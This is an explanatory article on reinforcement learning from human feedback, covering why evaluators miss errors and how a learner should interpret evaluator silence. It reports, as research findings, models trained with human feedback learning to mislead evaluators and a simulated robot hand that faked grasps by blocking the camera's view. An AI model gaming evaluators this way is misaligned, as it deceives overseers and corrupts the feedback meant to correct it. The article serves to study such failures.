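# Errors that human evaluators miss, and silence read as approval

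## How human judgements train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward, which is manageable for a board game but close to hopeless for a request like "write a helpful answer". Even a slightly wrong rule can reward behaviour nobody wanted. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with one that developers fit to the choices of human evaluators. It is best known through ChatGPT, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to work on preference-based learning that two groups published independently in 2011.

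The method is appealing because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither perform nor define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on joint research with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. In under an hour, an evaluator compared about 900 pairs of short video clips, each time picking the one closer to a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward rule for the same trick by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

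Training on human judgements assumes that the evaluator can tell good outputs from bad by looking. A long legal summary or a program with a subtle bug is much harder to judge than a backflip, and evaluators overlook mistakes in such outputs. A missed error (a mistake in an output that the evaluator assessed and did not flag) matters more in training than in ordinary proofreading, because the system learns from the approval.

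### From sampled answers to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later accounts treat as standard. The researchers started with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts.

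For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers give 36. The researchers gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to fit a reward model, a second language model altered to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number.

In the last stage they trained the policy, which is the usual name for the model whose behaviour the training changes, to write answers with high scores. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. For each prompt *x* the policy writes an answer *y*, the reward model returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. In its simplest form, the quantity to maximise is the average of

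$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy writes this answer, and π_start is the same probability for the model before this stage. The second term, known as a KL penalty, lowers the score when the policy has made an answer much more likely than it used to be, and β sets by how much. It is meant to stop the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so if the starting model already produced a certain kind of fluent mistake, the penalty hardly discourages it.

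Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the models trained this way made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Human feedback is well suited to reducing this kind of mistake, because the contractors could check answers against the supplied text. But the percentages come from the contractors' own marks, so they leave out any invention the contractors missed.

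Ranking is only one way to collect judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes evaluators who score a single answer from one to five, say how strongly they prefer one of two answers, or click a thumb up or down in a chat window. Even when evaluators mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, developers commonly reduce it before training to a record of which answer the evaluator preferred.

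Developers also rarely run the sequence just once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so they can correct a bad lesson from one round in the next if somebody has noticed it. Developers now also combine RLHF with other methods, notably training on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. They still use human choices, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Lambert notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from other models. The word "evaluator" here covers both people and the models that stand in for them, since those models can have biases of their own.

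### How a comparison becomes a score

The reward model has to turn "this one is better than that one" into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a score and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

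*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win. Here, a human's choice between two outputs takes the place of the game.

To fit the scores, training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that evaluators actually made. For a single comparison in which they chose answer *w* (the winner) over answer *l* (the loser), the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

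$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance of the actual choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the winner is 2 points ahead, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13, so training changes the scores only a little. If the winner is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training makes a larger change, raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's.

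The predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of them, so no point on the scale stands for "correct". Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero, but that zero is a convention. A high score means only that people would probably prefer this answer to most others.

### One wrong answer on its way through

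In an invented example, a tenant uploads a long lease and asks how much notice to give before moving out. The main clause requires two months, but an amendment near the end changes this to three. Answer A says two months, quotes the main clause and explains it in a friendly paragraph. Answer B says three months and mentions the amendment, but is curt and a little clumsy. The evaluator finds the main clause, sees that it matches A, and ranks A first.

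The data records the prompt, the two answers and the fact that A won. It doesn't show that the evaluator read one clause and skipped the amendment. Suppose another tenant's lease has no amendment, so "two months" is right. The evaluator does the same check and makes the same choice, and the new record has the same form. The loss formula contains the two scores and which answer won, but no term for whether the winner was true. If the score gaps are the same, training pushes up the wrong answer's score as strongly as the right one's. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that evaluators weigh correctness together with helpfulness, politeness and clarity, and that all of this reaches the reward model as a single preference.

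Suppose both answers had said two months. The mistake could not then affect the ranking, because both answers would share it. The evaluator would pick the better-written one, and a wrong answer would again enter the data as the preferred one. Lambert warns that the chosen answer in preference data is often just better than the alternative, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. A model can still learn something useful about writing from such a comparison, but nothing about the amendment.

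If the evaluator had read to the end of the lease, they would have ranked B higher, and training would have pushed the model in the right direction. The pipeline therefore responds only to errors that change an evaluator's ranking.

One bad comparison among many thousands does little harm. Christiano and colleagues' version of the formula assumes a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, so the predicted chance of any choice never rises above 95%. That is a sensible allowance for accidental choices, which affect good and bad outputs alike and tend to cancel out as data accumulate. Overlooking an amendment is different because it favours the same kind of answer every time. If evaluators choose the wrong, friendly answer over the right, clumsy one in 70% of such comparisons, the scores that best fit those choices put the wrong answer ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. More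 data of the same kind will only make the estimate of that lead more certain. The policy then trains against these scores on prompts for which no person ranks the answers.

### Three rewards and the false positive rate

It helps to have separate names for what went wrong here. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- The **true reward** is what developers actually want, such as a correct answer or a program that works. Establishing it can take several experts with no time limit, which is far too expensive for training at scale.
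- The **human reward** is what evaluators approve in practice, usually working alone and against the clock.
- The **training reward** is the automatic score that training maximises, most often the output of a reward model.

The tenant's wrong answer has a true reward of zero but a good human reward. Once the reward model has learned from enough similar comparisons, the answer also gets a good training reward.

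The training reward can differ from the human reward, and the human reward can differ from the true one. As an example of the first, Wen and colleagues cite a summarising system that scored highly on an automatic measure of word overlap, though its summaries were barely readable. Anyone who looked at them could see the problem and reject them. When the human reward differs from the true one, looking at the outputs doesn't help, because the people looking are the ones who made the mistake. Agreement among evaluators is also weak evidence that they are right. Contractors in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but evaluators can agree because they made the same mistake, as two people would if they both stopped reading a lease at its main clause.

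The false positive rate is the right measure for this second problem. It is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct, and it is easy to confuse with the overall error rate. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and accepts 54 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. The evaluator has made 24 mistakes, an error rate of 24%, but the false positive rate is 18 out of 40, or 45%. The approval rate is 72%, which makes the system look better than its true accuracy of 60%.

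To measure how often people accept wrong outputs, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they use tasks with a trusted answer key. Wen and colleagues asked people how confident they were that an output was correct and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. They compared the same model before and after RLHF, using questions that both versions had got wrong. People accepted the wrong answers more often after RLHF.

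### A robot hand in 2017

A gap between human judgements and the true reward appeared early, in the research that produced the backflip. OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to grasp objects, and evaluators judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked like it was grasping the object when it was holding nothing.

Evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasping, so the learned reward rose for positions that produced that look, and training made those positions more common without any need for scheming. The flat image gave evaluators little sense of depth, so a hand hovering in front of the object could earn the same approval as a real grasp. As an indication of the pace of such work, clips in the companion paper by Christiano and colleagues lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took an average of three to five seconds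 per comparison.

The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. Because the fix changed what evaluators could see, it suggests that the error came from their limited view, which theorists have since studied formally as a problem of partial observation. The researchers could make the fix only after someone noticed that the hand was empty. OpenAI conceded that the algorithm was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct", and an empty hand on a screen is among the easiest such errors to notice.

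### What people miss, and what a learner makes of silence

The people who watched the robot hand gave a mistaken judgement. Other gaps in the data arise because nobody gave a judgement. For example, a user reads an answer and closes the window, or an evaluator comments on the second paragraph of a report and says nothing about the other nine. Silence here means the absence of explicit feedback, positive or negative, on all or part of an output.

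Forms and buttons can record an evaluator's silence as a judgement. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, contractors could mark an output as containing a hallucination, meaning invented information. A "no" might come from a contractor who had compared every sentence with the source, or from one who had not thought to check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists a related fault, in which annotators who are unsure but must give a rating give one that may not reflect any preference.

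In the design of Christiano and colleagues, an evaluator who could not decide between two clips had two options, which had different effects on training. If the evaluator called the clips equally good, the pair counted as half a vote for each, which pulled the two scores together. If the evaluator said they were impossible to compare, the pair dropped out of the data and had no effect on the scores.

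Whether evaluators notice mistakes depends on their time, their knowledge and the material in front of them. How a learner should interpret silence is a separate question, and the answer depends on when people tend to speak up. Progress on one problem does not settle the other. A tool that points evaluators to the amendment at the end of a lease does not help a learner interpret the answers that users read and closed without comment. A learner that concluded nothing from silence would still pick up the wrong notice period from an evaluator who checked the main clause, missed the amendment and confidently ranked an answer that gave it first.

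## Why evaluators miss errors

An evaluator may approve "two months" despite the amendment to the lease for several reasons. They may have forty more answers to rank that afternoon and stop reading at the main clause. They may read the amendment but not know that it overrides the clause. The answer's friendly tone and accurate quotation may make them think its writer checked. Or the last thirty answers may all have been right, so checking this one hardly seems worthwhile.

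Evaluators miss errors because they have too little time or attention, have too little expertise, are swayed by a persuasive presentation, or already believe that the system is usually right. Several of these causes often affect the same judgement. Distinguishing them is still useful, because extra time does little for an evaluator who doesn't know how amendments work, while one who never reads that far gains little from legal training.

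### Time and attention

Checking a fact takes longer than noticing a clumsy sentence, so hurried evaluators tend to judge what they can assess quickly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals to answer but only 0.64 for factual errors. A wrong date has to be looked up, whereas a refusal is obvious on reading. A separate group of workers gave the same outputs an overall score from one to five, and factual errors lowered those scores far less than refusals did. Reward models learn from similar overall judgements.

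Evaluators miss some errors, such as the missing amendment, because nothing on the page shows them. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that draft clinical notes, gives an encouraging figure for human checking in general. Clinicians' review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, though clinicians, unlike most evaluators, were in the room when the patient spoke. *For the record* also cautions that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent.

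### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether the tone of an answer changes how many errors people find in it. They instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the results with ordinary outputs. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked the errors. The three researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

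The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did in all three conditions, by 5.3 percentage points for cautious answers, 16.2 for ordinary ones and 22.3 for assertive ones. These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction had made much more common. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

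Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an impression of the whole answer first and let it influence their judgement of the details. An evaluator who works this way will find too few errors in an answer that sounds good and too many in one that sounds bad. As a test of attention, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer written for a different prompt. The workers marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the missed errors, since workers rated the misplaced answer lower than the one next to it more than 97% of the time.

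Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show whether the tone raised the scores or better answers tended to be more assertive. The researchers had a stake in the hypothesis and acted as their own experts, which is a weakness. The models date from 2023, and the workers had no special training. Even so, the gap between 5 and 22 points is large, and a one-sentence instruction was enough to change the tone.

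### The belief that the system is usually right

Automation bias and confirmation bias can both lead evaluators to miss errors. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it, so an evaluator may not check the answer at all. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which somebody follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which somebody fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs and discount the rest, which can make a check unreliable even when an evaluator does one.

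Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to test whether the label "AI" alone makes professionals less likely to correct a mistake. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The researchers randomly assigned whether the mark was said to come from a colleague or an AI grading system, and whether the pupil deserved 8 (four right answers) or 2 (one right answer). Each teacher then entered the mark they thought fair, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

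When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the correct mark if they thought a colleague had set it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. Before any adjustment, the average error was about 14% larger in the AI group. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the suggested mark was too generous, teachers' beliefs about who had set it made no detectable difference.

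The effect of the label is small compared with the errors that teachers let through under either label. A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been three points out. Even when teachers thought a colleague had set the harsh mark, they removed on average only a little over half of that error. The correct answers were listed in front of them, so they can't have lacked the knowledge to do better. They may have lacked the motivation, since each completed survey earned a charity fifty cents and each teacher corrected just one exercise.

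It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Teachers also rated the grader on qualities such as ability, fairness and responsibility, and Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings may partly reflect the marks. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they deferred to it out of respect.

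A run of good answers can influence evaluators much more than a label does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures don't carry over directly to any real product.

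In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in other professional radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight and on average performed no better when they saw them. Experts therefore don't always defer to machines. Their deference probably depends on what they expect of the system, and a warning can change those expectations a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been warned, but the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

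It is hard to argue someone out of believing that a system is usually right, because the belief may be true. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that writes 100 mathematical papers a day, of which 99 are correct. A reader who accepted every paper would be right 99% of the time but would have a false positive rate of 100%.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Evaluators usually face more than one of these causes at once. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew a model was usually right and lacked the expertise to judge its answers unaided, but had plenty of time to look things up. The 106 participants were freelancers based in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In one question, participants had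 to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in a single word.

For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and set the slider again. Finally, they searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI help and set the slider a last time. Debate researchers call it open consultancy when a model argues for the answer it chose and nobody argues against it. The instructions described the model as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was correct on 75% of the questions. A random half of the participants also received six research suggestions written by the same model, such as looking up what one of the two Lojban words means.

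Participants with the suggestions answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores are close to the 75% a participant would have got by accepting every answer unread. The same team had found a similar result in an earlier experiment, in which 192 people could question a model freely. Those who had only this help got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%.

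Participants grew more confident in the model's answer when they read it, and more confident again after searching the web, whether the answer was right or wrong. They showed some ability to tell the difference, since their odds on the model's answer grew by about twice as large a factor between the first slider setting and the last when the answer was right. But 20 minutes of checking typically left them surer of a wrong answer than they had been before.

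Three participants' written explanations suggest that they missed errors because they took failing to find a contradiction as a reason to believe the model's answer. One, after researching a point of evidence law, "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer" and chose the model's wrong answer. Another found nothing that specifically disputed the model and wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". A third did not understand the question well enough to decide, and leaned towards the model because it was right more often than not.

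It is a reason, but how good a reason depends on how likely the search was to turn up a contradiction if there was one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is right before any research, and *d* the chance that research would expose a wrong answer. If research never casts doubt on a right answer, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

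If an answer has a 75% chance of being right before anyone checks it (*p* = 75%), an expert whose research would expose nine out of ten wrong answers can be 97% sure of it after finding nothing wrong. A layperson whose research would expose only two in ten should be just 79% sure. The participant who found nothing to dispute the model felt they could have put 100% on its answer.

Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is therefore reasonable, even if the answer later proves wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase they observed to confirmation bias. Participants may also have overrated their own research, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

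The research suggestions might have helped expose errors, but many were poor. For the 12 questions that the model had answered wrongly, specialists judged that 39% of the suggestions would probably help a non-expert find the right answer. Among those the model had marked as high priority, the share was only 55%. In the first of two groups of recruits, participants with the suggestions did slightly worse than those without, perhaps because they worked through the list mechanically. That difference disappeared in the second group, whose members earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose after research.

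A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also describes ten people who answered the questions using only web search, without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 for the participants who saw the model's answer and received no suggestions. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer first may pull both good and bad evaluators towards the model's own accuracy. This is only a possibility, because the group had just ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random.

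The main experiment used laypeople, and a lawyer or surgeon would have found contradictions more often. The two-option format also made deference easy, because a participant who found nothing in favour of B was left with A. The reader of a long report, by contrast, can reject one paragraph and keep the rest. The version of GPT-4 used was from June 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the experiment can't show whether the remaining mistakes are easier or harder to find.

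### Experts reading proofs and code

People who know the subject contribute knowledge that the participants in the main experiment could not. The same researchers' reanalysis of earlier human–model teams suggests that some did well because people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. In research mathematics, though, even specialists have to work hard to check whether an AI's answer is right.

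Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the results. Two or three specialists read each of the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written it. They often noticed that a proof handled the routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes with a remark that it followed from standard arguments. A reader who can check only some of such a proof may miss an error in the hardest step, because most of the passages they might pick will be correct.

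In one case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a known result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a negligible set of exceptions. Those exceptions were the central difficulty of the problem, so the proof failed. The organisers thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate, but all three referees recommended rejection. On another problem, the same system deduced the desired result immediately from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. A different system's proof relied on a supposed fact from the literature that turned out not to be there. The referees spent a lot of time on it and concluded that the statement was probably true but would need substantial work to prove.

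Specialist referees with time to read can evidently catch errors that almost anyone else would miss. Their reports can't show which errors they missed, because there is no other record of the errors to compare them with. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the reports to build a test for automatic proof checkers, with 24 known errors in 16 proofs. If a checker found a real error that every referee had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm.

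A second, independent check can show what the first one missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated into a language a computer can check. After further stages of human review, the researchers had two AI models search the translations for mistakes. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, or 22%, which the researchers confirmed and corrected. In 7 further cases the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. This is a rare count of errors that careful experts missed, but people wrote the translations, so it isn't evidence about AI-written text in particular. The 22% is also a share of approved statements, so calculating a false positive rate would require knowing how many faulty statements the reviewers had caught.

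Evidence about code is weaker, because it describes programmers' attitudes and habits rather than their performance on code with known bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, in which 46% of developers said they distrusted AI output and 33% said they trusted it. However, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which developers skipped critical review of AI-written code and rated it as more secure than code written by people, despite evidence to the contrary. Both findings can be true, since a developer who distrusts AI code in general may still approve a particular function that looks fine and runs.

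Models used in place of human evaluators make some of the same mistakes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examines an automatic grader built on OpenAI's o3 model. The grader's scores were more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%. The researchers read 50 of its worst misjudgements and found that it gave too much credit to sophisticated but incorrect arguments and often treated a fatal gap as a minor omission. It also made more errors on proofs written by o3 than on those written by other models. Models that can solve a problem can still misjudge a solution to it. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems that the models could solve from scratch.

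## What an evaluator's silence tells the learner

When an evaluator comments on only some passages of a report, the learner needs a rule for interpreting the rest, and designers have chosen different rules. Some systems take feedback from electrical signals in the brain and detect only the reaction to an error. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), when these systems detect no such reaction, they assume by default that the feedback is positive or that there is none. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model classifies users' replies, and its prompt tells it to count moving on as positive but to lean towards negative when a reply sounds neutral. A debate judge must similarly decide how to treat a claim that one side leaves unanswered.

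How a learner should interpret silence depends on the evaluator's feedback strategy, which is their habit of responding or staying silent after good and bad behaviour. Many dog trainers reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can conclude that it did something wrong. If a trainer only scolded, the dog could take silence as approval.

### A model of praise, criticism and silence

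Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, expressed this idea as a probabilistic model and tested it on people who trained a cartoon dog. The dog stood in the middle of a field, and every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge. The dog then ran up, down, left or right. Participants could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The learning program did not know that the dog should run left when a rat appeared on the left, so it had to learn the correct response to each of the twelve points from feedback.

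The model divides the evaluator's response into two steps. The evaluator first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. They then decide whether to respond. After an action they consider correct, they stay silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise reward it. After an action they consider incorrect, they stay silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punish it. This gives two probabilities of silence:

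$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^{+} + \varepsilon\mu^{-}$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu^{+} + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^{-}$$

In the first line, (1 − ε)μ⁺ is the chance that the evaluator recognises a correct action and says nothing. The other term, εμ⁻, is the chance that they mistake it for an incorrect one and still say nothing. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

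$$(1-2\varepsilon)(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$$

If evaluators are right more than half the time, the first bracket is positive. Silence is then evidence that the action was correct when μ⁺ is larger than μ⁻, and that it was incorrect when μ⁻ is larger. If the two are equal, silence gives no information about the action.

Loftin and colleagues distinguish four strategies by whether a person responds to more than half of the correct actions and whether they respond to more than half of the incorrect ones. The table shows how often each strategy occurred in their first two studies.

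| Feedback strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | What silence suggests | Training sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually reward | Usually punishment | Little or nothing | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually reward | Usually silence | The action was wrong | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | The action was right | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | Little or nothing | 3 |

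Silence can count for or against an action, depending on the evaluator's strategy. Suppose the dog has no idea where to run, so each direction has a 25% chance of being right. It runs left and the evaluator does nothing. If the evaluator is reward-focused, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and an error rate of 5%, the probability of silence is 14% if left was right and 86% if it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that left was right then falls from 25% to about 5%. If the evaluator is instead punishment-focused, with μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1 and the same error rate, silence raises that chance from 25% to about 67%.

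The 227 sessions in the table came from 105 people. Only six sessions, fewer than 3%, followed the punishment-focused strategy, the one that justifies reading silence as approval. This is partly because some participants came from online dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is common. In later studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, people trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Of the 519 sessions that Loftin and colleagues report for these four learners, 86% were balanced, 11% were reward-focused and only four sessions were punishment-focused.

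Those proportions probably don't carry over to people who check long documents. Few reviewers of a legal summary would praise every correct sentence, and many would comment only on faults. But the experiments show that silence doesn't naturally mean approval in every task, and that people doing the same task can mean different things by it.

### When the learner assumes the wrong strategy

Loftin and colleagues used simulated evaluators to measure how a wrong assumption about the evaluator's strategy affects learning. The learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid and had to identify which of 192 possible behaviours the evaluator wanted. With a punishment-focused evaluator, a learner that assumed the right strategy identified the behaviour after an average of 51 steps. A learner that assumed a balanced strategy, and therefore ignored silence, needed an average of 191. A learner that assumed a reward-focused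 strategy failed in most runs because it interpreted the evaluator's silent approval as criticism.

The results were similar with a reward-focused evaluator. The learner with the right assumption needed 65 steps, and the one that ignored silence needed 153. A learner that took silence as approval again failed in most runs. Ignoring silence made learning two to four times slower, but interpreting it as the opposite of what the evaluator meant usually prevented learning.

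A learner can sometimes infer the evaluator's strategy. Loftin and colleagues built a version that does this using situations in which explicit feedback has already indicated the right action. If the evaluator has usually responded to right actions and ignored wrong ones in those situations, the strategy is probably reward-focused, and the learner can treat silence elsewhere as evidence that an action was wrong. In a study that 26 people completed, most of them with dog-training experience, this version learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence.

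Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) explain in *Learning Something from Nothing* why recording silence as a reward of zero isn't neutral. If praise counts as +1 and criticism as −1, zero falls between them, so it is unclear whether the learner should keep the action or try something else. If the learner averages its rewards, the value of an action that earned praise early on also drifts back towards zero once the evaluator stops responding, even if they stopped because they were satisfied.

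### Adding missed errors to the model

The published model uses a single error rate, ε, for both correct and incorrect actions. That is reasonable for the dog game, where one participant blamed mistakes on "hitting the wrong buttons". Loftin and colleagues estimated the rate at 8.5% in the first two studies and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. They could base these estimates only on explicit feedback, because a participant who did nothing left no record of what they thought.

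A single rate fits long or technical outputs poorly. An evaluator may rarely criticise a correct paragraph and still accept many wrong ones. The following example therefore extends the published model by giving good and bad outputs separate error rates. Let ε_good be the share of good outputs that the evaluator misjudges as bad, and ε_bad the share of bad outputs that they take to be good. The second of these is the false positive rate. The formulas become

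$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{good}) = (1-\varepsilon_{\text{good}})\mu^{+} + \varepsilon_{\text{good}}\mu^{-}$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{bad}) = \varepsilon_{\text{bad}}\mu^{+} + (1-\varepsilon_{\text{bad}})\mu^{-}$$

As an invented example, consider a reviewer who mostly comments on faults, with μ⁺ = 0.9 and μ⁻ = 0.1. Suppose 70% of the outputs are correct and the reviewer misjudges 5% of those. The reviewer is then silent after 86% of correct outputs. What the learner can conclude from silence depends on how many errors the reviewer misses.

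| Bad outputs the reviewer takes to be good | Silence after a bad output | Chance that an output is correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 93% |
| 60% | 58% | 78% |
| 95% | 86% | 70% |

The middle row, for example, comes from

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.86}{0.7 \times 0.86 + 0.3 \times 0.58} \approx 0.78$$

With a false positive rate of 95%, the reviewer is just as likely to be silent after a bad output as after a good one, so silence leaves the learner's estimate that the output is good at its initial 70%. This happens whenever the two error rates add up to 100%. A designer might not notice, because a learner that treated every silence as approval would still be right 70% of the time, since 70% of the outputs are good. The other 30% of the time, it would reward a bad output.

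When a reviewer misses 60% of errors, explicit praise is hardly more reliable than silence. Praise raises the chance that an output is correct to 79%, and silence raises it to 78%, because both follow from the reviewer's judgement that the output is good. Persuading this reviewer to praise the outputs they like would make their opinion clearer, but it would do almost nothing about the errors they miss.

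The learner also can't discover the problem by counting responses. Out of 1,000 outputs, this reviewer would on average leave 776 without comment, praise about 85 and criticise about 140. A sharper reviewer who missed only 5% of errors would produce the same averages if 88% of the outputs were correct instead of 70%. In both cases the reviewer believes that 84.5% of the outputs are good, and their responses depend only on that belief. If criticism becomes rarer during training, the learner can't tell from the totals alone whether the outputs have improved or their errors have become harder to notice.

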